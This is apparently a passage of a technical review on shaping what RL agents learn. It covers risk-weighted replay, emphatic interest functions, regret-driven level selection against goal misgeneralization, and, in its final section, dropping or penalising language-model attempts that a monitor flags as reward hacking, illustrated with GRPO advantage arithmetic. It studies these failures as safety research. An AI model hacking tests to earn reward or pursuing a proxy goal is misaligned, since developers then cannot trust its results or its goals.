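With only two possible outcomes, any method that values the gamble at −1 must treat the chance of winning as 49.5% instead of 60%. The methods differ when there are more outcomes or more steps. Biased replay gives extra weight to the worst memories, while the asymmetric rule gives extra weight to every outcome that is worse than expected. The asymmetric rule's $\kappa$ is also fixed, so how it values one gamble doesn't depend on how many other risky actions exist or how often the agent tries them.

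Shen and colleagues found evidence that weighting errors differs from changing rewards when decisions come in sequence. They had 30 people play 80 rounds of an investment game with three linked decisions per round, then fitted several learning models to the choices. Applying a utility function to each reward before learning improved a standard measure of fit by only 23 points over standard Q-learning, while applying it to the error improved the measure by 500. The study tested people, so it doesn't show how best to build a safe agent, but it does show that the two kinds of change can lead to visibly different behaviour.

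Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, call the asymmetric rule a heuristic because the cautious policies it produces do not formally correspond to the exponential-utility objective. They derive a different update whose estimates reflect both the mean and the variance of the outcomes in a known way.

Concentrating on bad outcomes can also stop an agent from discovering good strategies. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) proved that standard methods which optimise for the worst returns can get stuck because they tend to ignore strategies that sometimes do very well. In the paper's remedy, the sampler favours episodes with difficult conditions, while the optimiser still learns from the strategies that succeed in them. The proof doesn't cover biased replay, but an agent could plausibly have the same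 problem if replayed failures far outnumber its few real successes.

### Risk-weighted replay in driving

Szlak and Shamir's convergence result covers agents that store their value estimates in a table, and the two grids they test are far smaller than any practical task. With a neural network, replaying one action's worst outcomes would also shift the estimates for similar actions, including safe ones. No direct follow-up seems to have tested how far the caution would spread to other actions.

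Researchers on automated driving have used related samplers, though mostly alongside other safety measures. *Dynamic Residual Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Safety-Critical Scenarios Decision-Making* (2025) sampled driving experiences in proportion to a risk score based partly on the time left before a collision. In a simulated junction where groups of pedestrians cross unexpectedly, the collision rate was 4%, compared with 97.5% for a standard method, and the cars drove more slowly. But the system also had a second policy that corrected dangerous actions and a separate safety reward, and no experiment isolated the effect of replay. It also applied importance-sampling weights, which may have cancelled some of the sampling bias.

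Whether the replay biases a table of learned values also depends on the risk score. A score based only on the situation before the car acts favours dangerous states, which wouldn't bias the table, while one based on what happened next favours bad outcomes, as Szlak and Shamir's does. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines several signals and gives the highest priority to moments when a human took over, followed by near misses.

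Other driving researchers treat extra caution from bad memories as a fault. *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) warns that early training produces so many collisions that the model can become overly conservative. The remedy is to store collisions and safe trips separately and draw half of each training batch for the risk predictor from each store. This limits collisions to half the batch early on, when the car crashes often. If the car later crashes on only 5% of its trips, collisions still make up half of each batch, which is ten times their true rate.

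*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses an explicit cost, rather than biased sampling, to specify which risks the agent should avoid. It samples transitions with large errors in predicted reward or predicted cost more often, so that the agent learns from rare dangers sooner. An importance-sampling correction grows toward full strength during training to remove the bias that Szlak and Shamir rely on.

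## Interest functions: telling a learner which states matter

Giving some states extra weight has a lasting effect only when states share an estimate, whereas biased replay changes an agent's values even when each state has its own table entry. Sutton and colleagues let designers assign this weight explicitly through an *interest function* $i(s)$, which gives every state a number of zero or more. Learning then prioritizes accuracy in states with high numbers.

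Here accuracy refers to the value $v(s)$ of each state, the return that the agent can expect from there. If $\hat v(s)$ is the learner's estimate and $d(s)$ is the share of time that the agent spends in state $s$, the error to minimise is

$$\sum_s d(s)\, i(s)\,\big[v(s) - \hat v(s)\big]^2$$

Setting the interest to 1 everywhere gives the ordinary average squared error over the states the agent visits.

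### Two states that share an estimate

Suppose an agent cannot tell two states apart, so it uses a single value estimate for both. It spends 90% of its time in the common state, which has a value of 0, and 10% in the rare state, which has a value of 10. With equal interest in both states, the estimate with the smallest squared error is the average over visits, $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1$. If the designer sets the interest to 1 for the common state and 9 for the rare one, the two states carry equal weight and the best estimate is 5.

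Now offer the agent a sure reward of 3 instead of continuing:

| Estimates | Interest (common, rare) | Value the agent expects from continuing | Choice | Average result per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1, 1 | 1 | Takes the 3 in both states | 3.0 |
| Shared | 1, 9 | 5 | Continues in both states | 1.0 |
| Separate | Any positive numbers | 0 and 10 | Takes the 3 in the common state, continues in the rare one | 3.7 |

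The choice switches once the interest in the rare state is about 3.9 times the interest in the common one. The average result then gets worse, but this is consistent with the designer's priorities. If a visit to the rare state matters nine times as much as a visit to the common one, continuing everywhere is the better of the two options that treat both states alike. With a separate estimate for each state, the agent chooses correctly in both, and the interest function makes no difference in the end. Interest therefore determines where the errors fall when the learner has too little capacity to get every state right. Here the error in the rare state falls from 9 to 5, while the error in the common state rises from 1 to 5.

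A designer could also raise the shared estimate from 1 to 5 by adding 4 points to the reward for continuing. But if the agent later learned to tell the states apart, it would still continue from the common state, because 4 is more than 3. With an interest function instead, the effect would disappear once the agent could tell the states apart.

### Why interest has to spread

The learner in this example could compare its estimate with complete returns. Most methods instead use *bootstrapping*, which means they update one estimate partly from another, as Q-learning does when it uses its estimate for the next state. Bootstrapping makes it risky to simply multiply each update by $i(s)$.

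*Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning* (Mahmood, Yu and colleagues, 2015) shows that value estimates can grow without limit if the learner updates only at the states of interest. Suppose a first state leads to a second, and then the episode ends. The learner uses a single parameter $\theta$ to value the first state at $\theta$ and the second at $2\theta$. There are no rewards, so both true values are 0, and the designer is interested only in the first state. If $\theta$ starts at 10, the learner moves from a state it values at 10 to one it values at 20, so it raises $\theta$. With a step size of 0.1 and no discounting, $\theta$ becomes 11, then 12.1, and keeps growing. An update at the second state would lower $\theta$, but the learner never makes one because that state has an interest of zero.

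The remedy is to pass interest on to the states whose estimates the learner relies on. In the simplest case, the learner keeps a running total called the *follow-on trace*:

$$F_t = i(S_t) + \gamma F_{t-1}$$

It multiplies each update by this number instead of by $i(S_t)$ alone. In the two-state example, both updates then have a weight of 1. The first still raises $\theta$ from 10 to 11, but the second lowers it to 6.6, and repeated passes bring it to 0.

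The full algorithm, *emphatic temporal-difference learning*, makes two adjustments. The first is for *off-policy* learning, in which the agent follows one policy while learning about another. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the probability of the chosen action under the policy being learned about, divided by its probability under the policy being followed. It scales the interest that passes from one step to the next:

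$$F_t = i(S_t) + \gamma \rho_{t-1} F_{t-1}$$

The second adjustment depends on how much the learner bootstraps. A setting $\lambda_t$ between 0 and 1 says how far it relies on the rewards that actually follow (1) or on the estimate for the state it has reached (0). The weight on the update, which Sutton and colleagues call the *emphasis*, is

$$M_t = \lambda_t\, i(S_t) + (1-\lambda_t)\,F_t$$

Suppose the first state of a chain has an interest of 1, all later states have an interest of 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and the target and behavior policies are the same. The second state then gets an emphasis of 0.9 with full bootstrapping ($\lambda = 0$), 0.45 with $\lambda = 0.5$, and 0 with no bootstrapping ($\lambda = 1$).

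Sutton and colleagues proved that the expected update is stable when the estimates are linear in the features (the numbers that describe each state), every state has positive interest, and the agent sometimes tries every action that the other policy would take. Mahmood and colleagues report a later proof that the estimates converge, under suitable step sizes, even if some states have zero interest. With bootstrapping, the estimates generally settle near, but not exactly at, the minimum of the interest-weighted error, because the targets contain the learner's own errors.

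### When states share a policy

So far, interest has affected choices only through value estimates. Imani, Graves and White (2018), in *An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings*, put it directly into the objective for learning a policy:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_s d(s)\,i(s)\,v_{\pi_\theta}(s)$$

Here $d(s)$ describes the policy that collects the data. If the agent can choose its action separately in every state, one policy is best everywhere, and the interest function cannot change which policy that is. But when several states have to share a rule, the interest function helps determine which state's best action the rule selects.

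Imani and colleagues proved that the correct gradient weights each state by its emphasis, which includes the interest that flows in from earlier states. Older methods weight states only by how often the data-collecting policy visits them. To show the difference, they built a problem with a start state and two later states that look identical to the policy. Action A is best in one later state and action B in the other, and A is the better compromise. The data-collecting policy takes A a quarter of the time, so the start state makes up 50% of the data and the two later states make up 12.5% and 37.5%.

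The learner started near the best policy, with a 90% chance of choosing A in every state. The older update lowered this chance because the state that calls for B appears three times as often in the data as the state that calls for A. That made the state that calls for A less valuable, so the learner stopped heading there and ended up choosing B everywhere, which is worse than its starting policy. Emphatic weighting accounts for how often the learned policy would reach each state. Without discounting, the theorem's formula gives initial weights of $0.125 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.575$ for the state that calls for A and $0.375 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.425$ for the other. With emphatic weighting, the learner reached the best available policy. Both methods used the same reward and an interest of 1 in every state, and the results are averages over 30 runs.

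In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings*, Graves, Imani and colleagues (2021) proved that the older method cannot settle on the best policy in this problem. They also showed that the two methods reach the same solution when the policy has enough capacity, which may explain why the older method often works well in practice.

### Choosing the interest by hand

Designers have mostly tested hand-set interest on small problems. *Selective Credit Assignment*, by Chelu, Borsa and colleagues (2022), gives an example in which a learner with two parameters estimates the values of three states, each worth 1. The third state's estimate is always the sum of the other two. Weighting the states equally gives estimates of 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3. If the designer ignores the first state, the learner can get the other two exactly right, but its estimate for the first falls to 0.

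In *Continual Auxiliary Task Learning* (2022), an agent in an open two-dimensional world learned separate predictions about several goals. Each prediction had an interest of 1 in the quadrant containing its goal and 0 elsewhere. Over 30 runs, the agent learned faster and reached lower error than it did without an interest function. Error was measured over the states that each prediction's own policy would visit.

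Chelu and colleagues also tried selective weighting with a neural network on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. They replaced half of the agent's observations with random noise, as a faulty camera might, which badly hurt an agent that weighted all observations equally. They then gave the noisy frames zero weight and adjusted $\lambda$ so that the agent also stopped using its estimates for those frames as targets. Together these changes restored the original performance over five runs. The emphatic remedy would instead have kept updating any frame whose estimate the agent relied on. The experimenters told the agent which frames were noisy, but a real robot would have to detect them.

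### Learning the interest

Klissarov, Fakoor and colleagues (2022) write in *Adaptive Interest for Emphatic Reinforcement Learning* that a designer may not know which states deserve interest in larger problems, and that most practitioners set it to 1 everywhere. They give the example of a row of four states with a reward of 1 at the right end and 100 at the left. The agent starts nearer the right end and collects data with a policy that tends to go right. Fixed interests of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.001, from left to right, helped, but the agent still lacked a good policy after 500 updates. It learned much faster when the interest began at the far left and moved toward the start as learning progressed. The agent stored its values in a table and would eventually have found the right answer with the fixed interests too, so the moving interest only sped up learning.

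Their method, MINT, learns the interest function automatically. It updates the agent using the current interest function, checks how well the updated agent does, and adjusts the interest in the direction that would have made the update more useful. In one prediction task, in a four-room grid where some states had highly variable outcomes, MINT nearly halved the error compared with methods without emphasis. Setting the interest to the size of the temporal-difference error, which prioritized replay also uses, did almost as well. MINT tended to emphasise bottlenecks, such as doorways between rooms.

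A learned interest function records what helped the learner at a particular point in training, rather than which states a designer decided matter, and it may change as training continues.

Li, Cheng and Han (2026), in *Delayed Heuristic-Behavior-Target Coupling for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Inventory Control*, compute interest for an agent that orders stock either from a regular supplier that takes four periods to deliver or from a more expensive one that delivers at once. One policy, guided by simulations of the future, collects the data from which a second policy learns. Interest is high in states where paired simulations suggest that the guidance improves on the second policy, and emphasis carries that interest forward to the states that follow.

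The system started from policies partly trained by nine standard algorithms in two environments. In 17 of 18 comparisons, it had a lower average cost than continued training with the original algorithm. Each comparison used five training runs and equal numbers of interactions with the environment. But the gain may have little to do with interest. Removing the emphatic weighting had mixed effects on final cost, and Li and colleagues say they kept it for its theoretical advantages.

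### Weights that grow too large

The main practical objection to emphatic learning is that the follow-on trace can become enormous. In one of Sutton and colleagues' examples, the agent moves left or right with equal probability while learning about a policy that always goes right. Each move right has a ratio of 2, and each move left has a ratio of 0. With a discount factor of 0.9 and interest only in the first state, twenty moves right in a row multiply the trace by $1.8^{20}$, or about 127,000, though such a run has only about a one in a million chance. The average trace shrinks toward 0, but its variance grows without limit.

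In 50 runs of this problem with interest in every state, most of the emphatic learner's estimates soon approached the correct value, but a few jumped far away before returning. Ordinary off-policy learning diverged in every run. Mahmood and colleagues had similar trouble in a small gridworld where a miner collects gold and avoids traps. They set the interest to 1 in one block of the grid and 0 elsewhere, and estimated how much gold the miner would collect under three policies it was not following. Some runs strayed far from the correct values until the researchers capped the size of each update, after which the estimates over 50 runs put the policies in the right order.

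A cap reduces the variance but introduces bias, so the learner no longer exactly follows the weights that the interest function implies. Alternatively, the learner can estimate the average emphasis for each state and use that instead of the trace from a single run. Graves and colleagues found that policy learning with these direct estimates matched or outperformed the older method in every setting they tested. Jiang et al. (2022), in *Learning Expected Emphatic Traces for Deep RL*, adapted the idea to replay buffers, where the learner does not see complete sequences of steps, and improved on their baseline agents in Atari games.

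Emphasis can also make learning more stable. In *Should All Temporal Difference Learning Use Emphasis?*, Gu, Ghiassian and Sutton (2019) tested cases in which the agent learns about the policy it is following, so every ratio is 1. Emphatic learning converged on two problems where the ordinary method diverged. It also predicted values better in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, but this advantage disappeared as bootstrapping was reduced to zero. They did not look for problems that favour the ordinary method. They also set the interest to 1 everywhere, so their results support emphatic weighting but not any particular choice of interest.

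### What an outsider can read from an interest function

A hand-written interest function is easier to inspect than the settings of a biased replay buffer, because it lists the designer's priorities state by state. But it does not show what the agent will do. In the shared-estimate example, interests of 1 and 9 lead to an estimate of 5 only because the agent spends 90% of its time in the common state. If it divided its time equally, the same interests would give an estimate of 9, and if each state had its own estimate, the interests would have no lasting effect. A state with zero interest may also carry a large weight if the learner uses its estimate to update states with nonzero interest.

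An outsider therefore needs to know how often the agent visits each state, how much it bootstraps and which states share features. If a designer built the features by hand, the outsider can inspect them to see which states have features in common. But a neural network learns its features during training, so two runs with the same interest function could spread the error over different states.

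## Choosing the situations an agent trains in

An interest function changes how much an agent learns from the states it visits. A designer can also change which states it visits by choosing where its training episodes begin or which levels of a game it plays. Researchers have done this to return an agent to situations it handles less safely than it could. They have also done it to find rare situations that reveal whether an agent has learned the intended goal or another goal that usually leads to the same behaviour.

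### Practising where the policy falls short

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) use the Racetrack benchmark, in which a simulated car learns to cross a grid without hitting a wall. The car earns 100 points for reaching the goal line, loses 20 for a crash and gets nothing for any other step. Its attempts to speed up or slow down fail a quarter to half of the time, depending on the map. On a large map, an agent that always begins at the starting line may rarely reach the goal.

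Their method, RARE, keeps an archive of states that the car has visited and starts new episodes from them. It concentrates on states with high *regret*, which is the gap between how well the best possible policy would do from a state and how well the current policy does. The training loop runs as follows:

1. The algorithm picks a starting state, either an original one or one from the archive, and restores the simulator to it.
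2. The agent drives from there until the episode ends, and its experience goes into a replay buffer.
3. The algorithm archives any visited state that looks informative, either because the agent's value estimates before and after the step disagree or because the state is unfamiliar.
4. The agent updates its network from the replay buffer with ordinary deep Q-learning.
5. After every 10,000 episodes, the algorithm cuts the archive to a fixed size, keeping states that differ from one another.
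6. It runs the current policy many times from each remaining state, for instance to estimate the probability of reaching the goal.
7. It estimates the regret of each state and sets new weights for the next round of learning.

Nobody knows how well the best policy would do, so RARE substitutes the best result it has recorded near the state:

$$\hat R(s) = E_{\text{best}}(s) - E_\pi(s)$$

Here $E_\pi(s)$ is the current policy's result from state $s$, scaled to between 0 and 1. If the algorithm has never evaluated a state near $s$, it sets $E_{\text{best}}$ to 1, which gives $s$ a high priority.

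One version of RARE starts more episodes in high-regret states. The other draws half of its starting states from the archive regardless of regret, but replays an episode more often if it began in a high-regret state. Both add 0.2 to every regret estimate so that no state's weight falls to zero. A state with a regret of 1 therefore gets six times the weight of a comparable state with none. As the agent improves from its original starting states, weight shifts toward the archived ones.

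Regret is more useful here than poor performance. Suppose the agent succeeds 40% of the time from one state, which is the best even a perfect driver could do, and 70% of the time from another, where it could reach 95%. A sampler that favours poor results would pick the first state, where the agent has nothing left to learn. Gros and colleagues tested this on a map with narrow passages that nobody can drive reliably. Without the regret estimate, the algorithm spent too much of its training in those passages, and restoring the estimate clearly improved the results.

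On the paper's example map, the probability of reaching the goal was 0.5 for standard deep Q-learning, 0.65 for Go-Explore, an earlier method that restarts from rarely visited states, and 0.74 for RARE. On three further maps, RARE beat all the baselines on the two harder ones and roughly matched them on the easiest. Gros and colleagues also tested RARE in MiniGrid, where an agent has to open a door and avoid moving obstacles. Deep Q-learning never found the goal, with or without prioritized replay. Go-Explore found it, and both versions of RARE did better than Go-Explore.

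These averages include only agents that ever reached the goal. If four of a method's five training runs failed completely and the fifth produced an agent that succeeded 70% of the time, the reported average would be 0.7. The averages therefore measure how well agents drive once they have found the goal, not how reliably training succeeds.

RARE also gets extra simulation, which it uses during training to estimate the probability of success from each archived state. Gros and colleagues wanted each estimate to be within 5 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, which takes up to about 740 simulated drives per state by a standard statistical bound. One map had 151 archived states, so a single evaluation there could use more drives than the 100,000 training drives in the whole run.

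### A safety criterion that cannot overrule the reward

The evaluation in step 6 can measure something other than the reward. Gros and colleagues ran RARE once with the average return as its criterion and once with the probability of reaching the goal. This probability affects training only through the weights, and it can conflict with the reward.

Suppose a fast route takes 10 steps and succeeds 90% of the time, while a slow route takes 40 steps and succeeds 99% of the time. With Racetrack's rewards and RARE's discount factor of 0.99, the fast route is worth about 80 points and the slow one about 67, assuming any crash happens on the last step. Maximising reward therefore means choosing the fast route, even though the slow one is better by the safety criterion.

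If the agent takes the fast route and the algorithm has recorded a 99% success rate nearby, the starting state has a regret of 0.09 and gets some extra weight. But each update still uses the discounted reward. Extra practice makes the agent's estimates more accurate, and accurate estimates favour the fast route. Unlike Szlak and Shamir's biased replay, RARE doesn't make failures look more common than they are, because its weights depend on where an episode began and not on how it turned out.

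RARE's weights, like an interest function, therefore have a lasting effect only when states share estimates. In that case, the safety criterion moves accuracy toward states where the agent fails more often than necessary. A designer who wanted the agent to take the slow route would still have to change the reward or the discount factor. None of the paper's baselines used a larger crash penalty, so the experiments do not show whether RARE is safer than that simpler change.

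### The right reward and the wrong goal

Changing the training situations matters more when the reward is correct but the agent learns the wrong lesson from it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, dodging enemies and obstacles on the way.

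In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the one it was trained on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists this among the ways an AI system can come to conflict with its developers' intentions.

Success rates can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that even this small gap may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

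The unintended goal, or *proxy goal*, can be a feature such as colour rather than a place. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward did not distinguish between colour and shape, because the two always went together.

Designers would struggle to fix this by rewriting the reward. When the coin is always at the end, a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end give the same number to every training run, so they produce the same updates. Doubling the value of the coin also doubles what the agent earns for running to the right. A penalty for reaching the end without the coin would never apply. More generally, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes training as ambiguous between two objectives if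 they have the same optimal policies in all the training situations. It proves that such training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong objective in other situations.

Changing the training data helps. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coin over only the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

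If informative levels are present but rare, a designer could also multiply the reward in those levels by 50. For an agent that maximises average return, this gives the same objective as making those levels 50 times as common relative to the others. But both remedies require the designer to know which levels are informative, and a designer who has not thought of the proxy goal will not know.

### An adversary that looks for regret

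In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) propose a way to find these levels automatically. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still do badly on the true goal. In their example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the corner, so a maze with the cheese elsewhere is usually distinguishing.

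Ordinary training, known as *domain randomization*, samples levels from a fixed distribution and maximises the average return. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in that distribution, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner does as well as possible in the other levels, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the best. If $\alpha$ is 0.001, training that stops within 0.001 of the optimum may well leave the mouse with this policy. If every level after deployment is distinguishing and ignoring the cheese lowers the return by more than 0.8 in each, its average return falls more than 0.8 below the best.

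Regret exposes the problem. For a policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, with $V$ as the expected return, it is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

The corner-seeking mouse has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when the cheese is elsewhere. An *adversary*, a procedure that picks the levels where regret is highest, will therefore concentrate on distinguishing levels however rare they were to begin with. Once the mouse learns to follow the cheese, its regret there falls and the adversary moves on. The agent is now minimising its worst-case regret over all distributions of levels $\Lambda$:

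$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum cannot misgeneralize by more than $\varepsilon$. If a policy can see which level it is in, it can act optimally in every level, so the minimum is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under any distribution of levels, including the one it meets after deployment. The proof does not use the proxy goal, so the designer does not need to know what it is. They also proved the converse, that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal under every distribution has worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum.

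The method changes the effective objective from average return to worst-case regret without changing the reward. This would make no difference to a perfect learner that trained on every level, because a policy that is optimal in every level satisfies both objectives. It matters in practice because training ends before the policy is perfect, and the weights determine where errors can remain.

The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the designer can train the agent in distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them, and that the reward is correct there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards are often wrong in unusual cases. An adversary could make such an error worse. If a flaw in the reward lets an agent earn an unusually high return in a rare level, an agent that has not yet exploited the flaw has high regret there, so the adversary will keep sending it to that level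 until it does.

The agent must also see everything relevant about the level. If two levels look the same but require opposite actions, every policy has some regret on that pair. The adversary can keep choosing those two levels, and the agent then has no incentive to reduce its regret on other levels below that amount.

An adversary that picks the levels with the lowest return can fill training with impossible ones. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested such an adversary, about 80% of the levels it kept for most training distributions were mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, and the agents learned almost nothing. Selecting by regret avoids this because an impossible level has low return but no regret. RARE's regret estimate likewise discounts passages that nobody can drive reliably.

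### Three mazes

In practice, the adversary is a buffer of levels. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) introduced this approach, which stores whole levels, whereas prioritized experience replay stores single steps. The algorithm scores each level by how much the agent might learn from it and replays high-scoring levels more often. According to *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), a simple score is the temporal-difference error, and levels that haven't been played for a long time also get priority.

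Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a version that scores levels by estimated regret and trains the agent only on replayed levels. If one new level in 1,000 is distinguishing, a batch of 4,096 contains about four. Domain randomization would train on each once, while this version can keep all four in its buffer and replay them until the agent's regret on them falls. A more flexible method, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of the levels it replays, for instance by moving walls.

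They compared these methods with domain randomization in three 13-by-13 grid mazes and varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. The last column gives the share that ordinary training needed before it generalised correctly.

| Environment | Usual training levels | Distinguishing levels | Proxy goal | Share needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the corner | About 10% |
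| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method generalised correctly when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. The strongest combination, ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret, was robust in all three environments at every share above zero. The exact calculation was possible only because a separate program could solve these small mazes. The other methods estimated regret as the best return achieved so far in a level minus the agent's current average return.

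Regret-based runs took about twice as long because the algorithm has to try out levels that the agent does not train on. But longer training did not fully close the gap for domain randomization. In Cheese on a Dish, it eventually recovered at a share of 0.1%. At lower shares, it was still less robust after 1,500 million steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

The experimenters had also made the dish easier to learn about by giving its position six input channels and the cheese's position only one. When each had one channel, domain randomization became fairly robust even with a small share of rare levels. The emphasis the rare levels need therefore depends on how strongly the network favours the proxy.

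### Where level selection fails

An adversary can only replay levels that it finds. The buffer methods became less reliable as distinguishing levels got rarer, and they failed when the training distribution contained none. ACCEL could handle this case, but only when the experimenters let its edits move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, which in effect supplied the missing situations. Maps of performance for different cheese positions also showed that an otherwise successful mouse still missed the cheese at some positions.

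Regret is also hard to estimate. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. If a level has three reachable chests but the agent has never opened more than one, the best recorded return is close to the agent's usual return. The level then appears to have almost no regret, so the adversary chooses levels where high scores are easier to achieve instead.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, agree that existing regret estimates often fail to identify challenging levels. Their new estimate identified such levels more reliably, and combining it with a new level generator consistently outperformed earlier methods, especially in larger environments.

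*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses *learnability* instead of estimating regret, favouring levels the agent solves only some of the time. (Fatemi's sampler for language-model problems follows a similar idea.) A common formula for learnability is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. This score could be a poor guide to misgeneralization. If a corner-seeking mouse reaches the cheese by accident in 5% of attempts, the level's learnability is about 0.05, compared with 0.25 for a level it solves half the time. The best-return estimate of regret ranks the two levels the other way, at roughly 0.95 and 0.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that learnability had not been studied in relation to goal misgeneralization.

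Even exact regret cannot distinguish a disappointing outcome from a harmful one, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, because it measures only the distance from the best possible result. An agent that gains 10 points where it could have gained 60 has the same regret as one that loses 50 points where it could have broken even, so an adversary would give both situations the same weight. They propose comparing the agent's result with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it.

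Regret-based selection has not proved to be the best general way to train capable agents, either. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing terrain for five simulated four-legged robots, in 350 training runs. No method was among the best for every robot and set of test levels. On moderately difficult random terrain, the Go1 robot succeeded 35% of the time after training on uniformly sampled terrain, 46% with prioritized level replay and 62% after training only on easy terrain. These tests measured whether the robots could walk, not which goal they had learned, so they do not contradict the maze results. They suggest that any capability gain from an adaptive method should be checked against training only on easy levels.

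The order of training situations can matter as well as their frequency. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, then retrained most of them on a second object. When the agents later chose between pairs of objects, their preferences from the first stage persisted, even for features that played no part in the second. If the two target objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. Swapping the order of the stages could substantially change the agent's final preferences.

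Brown and Young did not test regret-based selection, but their results suggest that distinguishing levels may help less if they come after the agent has learned a proxy. An adaptive adversary makes this timing hard to plan. As *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) explains, the levels chosen so far shape the agent, and the agent's behaviour then affects which levels are chosen next. The designer's settings therefore do not determine in advance which situations the agent will practise in, or when. Reconstructing that history would require a log of the levels played during training.

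## Dropping flagged attempts compared with penalising them

Choosing levels or starting states changes which problems an agent practises on. Developers who use a monitor to catch reward hacking in a language model can instead act on individual attempts at a problem, either dropping the flagged ones (screening) or penalising them. The model, the problems and the monitor can all stay the same, so comparing these two methods is an unusually direct way to compare changing emphasis with changing the reward. Unlike filtering a fixed set of examples before training, both methods act on attempts the model keeps producing, so their effects build up over training.

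### How GRPO scores a group of attempts

Most of the experiments use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that dates from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares the reward $r_i$ for each attempt with the average for the whole group of attempts at the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

This number, the *advantage*, takes the place of the return in the policy-gradient update, so an attempt with a negative advantage becomes less probable.

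Suppose the model makes four attempts at a programming exercise. One solves it and earns 3 points, one hacks the tests and also earns 3, and two fail and earn nothing. The mean is 1.5 and so is the standard deviation (dividing by the number of attempts, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does). The correct answer and the hack each get +1, so training reinforces both equally. The developer's choices change the advantages as follows:

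| Attempt | No intervention | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 6 | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1.00 | +1.73 | +1.41 | +1.41 |
| Hack | +1.00 | −0.58 | −1.41 | No push |
| Each failure | −1.00 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.71 |

A penalty of 3 cancels the hack's reward, so the algorithm treats a hack like any other failure. Only a larger penalty makes hacking score lower than failing.

Screening out the hack also changes the learning signal for the other attempts, because the algorithm recalculates the mean and the spread without the hack's reward. The correct answer therefore gets +1.41. If the developer only set the hack's weight to zero and left its reward in the calculation, the correct answer would still get +1.

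How the two methods differ depends on the other attempts in the group. If the hack is the only attempt that earns any reward, it gets an advantage of +1.73 without intervention. A penalty of 3 makes all four rewards equal, and screening leaves three equal rewards, so the model learns nothing from the group in either case. If the other three attempts are all correct, a penalty of 3 gives the hack an advantage of −1.73, while screening again produces no update. A penalty that only cancels the hack's reward therefore discourages hacking only when the group contains some correct answers, while screening never directly discourages the flagged attempt.

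### A first benchmark with three seeds

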